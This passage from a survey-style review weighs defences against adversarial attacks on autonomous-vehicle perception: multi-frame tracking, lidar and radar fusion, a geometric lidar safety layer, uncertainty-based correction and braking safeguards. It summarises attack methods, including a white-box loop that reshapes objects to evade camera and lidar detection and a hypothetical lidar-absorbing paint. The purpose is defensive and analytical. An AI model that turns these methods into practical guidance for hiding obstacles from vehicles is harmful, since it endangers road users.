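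Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers and traced how errors from each type of attack could pass through a vehicle's software. By their analysis, a patch that hides an object from the camera leads to a collision only if the car relies on the camera alone, the effect lasts through nearly every frame (they generally require at least 90%), and the object is close enough to require an immediate response. These are expert judgements about what is possible, not estimates of how often such collisions would happen.

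### Using several frames

A tracker can bridge short gaps in detection. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it accepted an object after three or four consecutive detections and deleted it after 5 to 40 consecutive misses, depending on the settings. At 20 images per second, 40 misses take two seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 30 m. Keeping objects that long would retain a briefly lost crate, but also a false obstacle, which could make the car brake unnecessarily. Waiting for four detections takes about 0.2 seconds, so the network has to find the crate 3 m further away.

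A segmentation network can also process several frames together. Rai and colleagues compared video-based methods with single-image methods on recordings of ordinary obstacles, without any attack. On their longest clips, which come from China and average almost 1,200 frames, the best video method scored 8.3 out of 100 for consistency between frames, and the best single-image method scored 1.6. On SOS, a set of shorter German clips, a single-image method scored 60 and the best video method scored 43.

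Using more frames did not help either. When Rai and colleagues increased the input of their video model from two frames to eight, its average precision on SOS fell from 65 to 17. They suspect that the frames were too far apart, because the clips contain only about three labelled images per second. A car at 15 m/s travels 5 m between labelled images, so an obstacle's size and position in the image can change considerably.

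The benchmark also leaves out many distant obstacles. Rai and colleagues removed objects smaller than 225 pixels from two of the German datasets and smaller than 100 pixels from an Indian one. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a half-metre box covers fewer than 225 pixels beyond about 33 m, but a car travelling at 20 m/s would need to detect it about 43 m away to avoid hitting it.

Averaging or tracking across frames cannot recover an obstacle that the network never detects. A crate that matches the road from every distance could remain hidden in every frame. An attacker can also exploit the tracker. Zhang and colleagues describe patches that shift an object's detected position in some frames, after which the tracker can turn the intermittent error into a continuous one.

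### Adding lidar and radar

A crate the colour of asphalt still shows up on lidar as a group of points above the road. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) note in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that stickers and paint change an object's texture but not its shape, so they barely affect lidar measurements. This is a strong reason to expect lidar to defeat most attacks that use colour alone.

How much lidar helps depends on how the software combines the sensors. Suppose the camera misses a grey crate in 60% of frames and the lidar misses it in 2%, independently of each other. If the car responds when either sensor detects the crate, it misses the crate in 0.6 × 0.02 = 1.2% of frames. If it responds only when both detect the crate, it misses the crate in 1 − 0.4 × 0.98 = 60.8% of frames. However, requiring both sensors to agree reduces false alarms. If each sensor independently reports a false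 obstacle in 1% of frames, the first rule produces false alarms in about 2% of frames and the second in 0.01%.

Even a car with lidar can miss plain objects. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Apollo had both a camera and lidar but still missed a shopping trolley and a rubbish bag in some positions.

Cao and colleagues showed that an attacker can also defeat both sensors at once by changing an object's shape. They had white-box access to the perception software and started from three-dimensional models of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone:

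1. The software calculates how the object would appear in the camera image and in the lidar's measurements on a given road.
2. It runs the perception networks for both sensors and measures how strongly they still detect the object.
3. It moves points on the object's surface slightly to weaken the detection, and repeats the process. Other constraints keep the shape printable and make it look like a worn or damaged object.

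Cao and colleagues tested three types of object in 100 recorded road scenes each, using the fusion software of Apollo and Autoware. The objects escaped detection in more than 91% of cases. On fusion software that they had not been designed for, their average success rate was about 75%. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the reshaped cone in all 100 runs but never hit a normal one.

The physical evidence is less complete. A lidar on a real vehicle missed a 3D-printed object in 107 of 108 frames, but Cao and colleagues tested camera and lidar together only in a miniature scene. In that scene, both sensors missed the objects at 85–90% of 20 random positions. No real car drove towards the cone under the software's control.

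This attack succeeded because of the object's shape, and it shows that a well-chosen shape can cause errors in both the camera and the lidar. The two sensors are therefore not necessarily independent. Paint causes errors only in the camera, so the attack does not imply that a painted crate would endanger a car with lidar.

Radar helps in fog and rain, which weaken lidar, but it provides less spatial detail than lidar. Zhang and colleagues report that passive tags made of specially structured materials can create false objects on radar or hide real ones. An attacker would need these tags as well as any paint used to fool the camera.

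Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, argue that combining sensors helps defend against attacks but also gives attackers a new target. They reviewed 48 studies and identified 20 attack methods. Most of the studies attacked a single sensor, few attacked sensor fusion, and real-world testing was limited. To illustrate the risk, they simulated creating a false obstacle by aiming an infrared laser at the camera and sending false laser returns to the lidar. Such an attack could make a car brake unnecessarily, but the simulation does not show that a similar attack could hide a real crate.

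### An independent collision-avoidance layer

Many cars already have automatic emergency braking, a last resort that works separately from the main driving software. However, Cao and colleagues cite tests in which the systems in popular car models failed to prevent 60% of crashes. Emergency braking can also lead to a rear-end collision.

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, propose a more predictable safety layer. They examined four fatal crashes that involved automated control and had public investigation reports. In three, the system failed to detect a truck, a white semitrailer or a crash attenuator (an energy-absorbing barrier). In the fourth, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and, as a result, ignored her. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a safety layer should establish whether something is in the way, but need not identify it.

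Their design uses the usual neural networks for normal driving. A separate safety layer detects obstacles with Depth Clustering, a geometric lidar algorithm that doesn't use a neural network, and compares them with those the main system detected. If the main system has missed an obstacle that the car could hit, the safety layer takes corrective action.

Depth Clustering takes the points hit by successive laser beams, from the lowest upwards, and measures the slope of the line between them. The line is horizontal when both points are on a flat road, but it rises when the second point is on a crate. If one beam meets the road 0.5 m in front of the crate and the next meets the crate 0.1 m above the ground, the line rises at about 11 degrees. This exceeds the algorithm's threshold of 10 degrees, so the algorithm marks the second point as an obstacle. Two points on the crate's upright side form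 a vertical line and are even easier to separate from the road.

Because the rule is so simple, Bansal and colleagues could calculate what it will detect. An obstacle has to be wide enough to catch a beam:

width ≥ π · Ψ · D / 180

Here Ψ is the horizontal angle between successive measurements in degrees, and D is the distance. For an example lidar with a 0.136-degree step, the minimum width is about 6 cm at 26 m and 18 cm at 75 m. Its 64 beams span 20 degrees. If evenly spaced, they would be about 15 cm apart in height at 26 m, so at least three would hit a half-metre crate. These conditions do not depend on the crate's colour, as long as its surface returns enough laser light.

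The detection range then sets a safe speed. Solving the stopping-distance formula for v gives

v = −a · t + √(a² · t² + 2 · a · D)

With the delay and braking used earlier, a car with a detection range of 75 m can travel at about 27 m/s (98 km/h) and still stop in time, provided the obstacle is large enough to detect at that range. By Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb, haze cuts the range to a tenth, or 7.5 m, which lowers the safe speed to 25 km/h. Dense fog cuts the range to a hundredth, or 0.75 m. The lowest beam of the example lidar reaches the road 6.7 m away, so this sensor could not detect obstacles at all in dense fog. The guarantee is therefore least useful in some of the conditions that also remove contrast from camera images.

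The obstacle's surface also matters. Bansal and colleagues' guarantee excludes extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent objects, because the laser light may not return to the sensor. An attacker could look for a paint that matches the road in visible light and also absorbs the lidar's infrared light. This would be harder than matching the road's colour alone, and Bansal and colleagues did not test such a paint.

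The layer might detect Cao and colleagues' reshaped cone, because they optimised its shape to fool neural networks, and a steep object that returns laser light should still satisfy the layer's geometric rule. Neither study tested this. Bansal and colleagues tested their layer with detection faults introduced through software, not with physical adversarial objects. The layer also needs lidar, so a car with only cameras cannot use it.

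### Correcting what the camera system reports

A car can also treat its camera system's output as uncertain and act on the worst plausible interpretation. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) tested this in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, using the CARLA simulator and a car that had to stay in its lane and keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Their method changes the information that reaches the controller, whereas Dawson and colleagues' RADIUM repairs the driving policy.

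Miao and colleagues recorded about 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states during three hours of simulated driving in varied weather. They used these to train a Bayesian neural network, which produces a range of possible answers instead of a single one. During a drive, the method works in three steps:

1. The camera system estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead and the car's position in the lane.
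2. The Bayesian network produces a set of true states that could have led to this estimate.
3. The software passes the riskiest of these states to the controller.

If the camera system estimates a distance of 30 m but the true distance could be anywhere from 22 to 33 m, the controller acts as if the vehicle were 22 m away.

Miao and colleagues tested 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. Without the correction, the car safely completed all nine drives in clear weather but left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in all 45 drives with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of these 45 drives (73%) safe, and those 33 took on average 2.8% longer than drives with perfect perception.

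The correction made all 15 unsafe drives safe with one steering controller, 12 with another and 6 with the third. All three setups used the same speed controller, so many of the remaining failures may have been lane departures rather than collisions.

In the 12 drives that stayed unsafe, the true state sometimes lay outside the set that the Bayesian network produced. The method guarantees safety only if the set always contains the true state, but in separate test data the set contained it 91.2% of the time. An adversarial obstacle could make this worse by causing errors unlike any in the training data. A missed crate is also harder to correct than a wrong distance. The set would have to include states with an obstacle ahead even when the camera system reports an empty road, and acting on the riskiest of these states could make the car brake on empty roads.

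Another approach is to filter the image before the network processes it. Chen and colleagues tried several filters against their digital patches. Within 20 m, randomly resizing and padding the images reduced the largest average distance error from 34 m to 5 m. But at 60 to 80 m, it turned an 8 m error into a 21 m error in the opposite direction. Blurring had smaller side effects but left an error of 26 m at close range. Even when a filter removes some of an attack's effect, the planner can still receive a badly wrong distance.

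### Adjusted braking and a side camera

Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested two simpler safeguards in the CARLA simulator. They used an image editor to alter a stop sign's texture with patterns inspired by published attacks. The car approached at 85 km/h and braked once its detector's confidence score for the sign was high enough.

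One safeguard adjusts the braking force to the remaining distance. The software estimates the distance from the sign's known height and its height in the image, and calculates the necessary deceleration:

a = v² / (2d)

A car travelling at 85 km/h (23.6 m/s) must decelerate at about 7.1 m/s² to stop before a sign 39 m away. If the sign is 25 m away, the car would need 11.1 m/s², which is more than the maximum of 9.81 m/s² that the software assumes. Braking harder can therefore make up for a short delay in detection but not for a long one.

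The other safeguard adds a side camera and applies the brakes fully when that camera detects the sign. The table shows where the car stopped in each test.

| Test | Stopping position |
|---|---|
| Unaltered sign | 4.3 m before the sign |
| Altered sign, no safeguard | 10.3 m past the sign |
| Altered sign, adjusted braking | 7.0 m before the sign |
| Altered sign, side camera | 3.0 m before the sign |

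Romano Martinez and colleagues then used both safeguards together at five sign positions on three maps, and report that the car stopped for the altered signs every time. In one test, the car began to brake 25.6 m from the sign and stopped in 2.55 seconds. Braking steadily from 85 km/h, it would have travelled about 30 m in that time and passed the sign. The car may have been going slower in this test, but they do not report its speed.

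The evidence for both safeguards is weak, because the study reports one stopping position per test and no repeated runs. Adjusted braking still depends on detecting the sign in time. A side camera helps only if the error in the first view doesn't also occur in the second, which is plausible for a pattern that works from a narrow range of angles. A grey crate is the same grey from the side, but it may have a different background there, so the second camera could still detect it.
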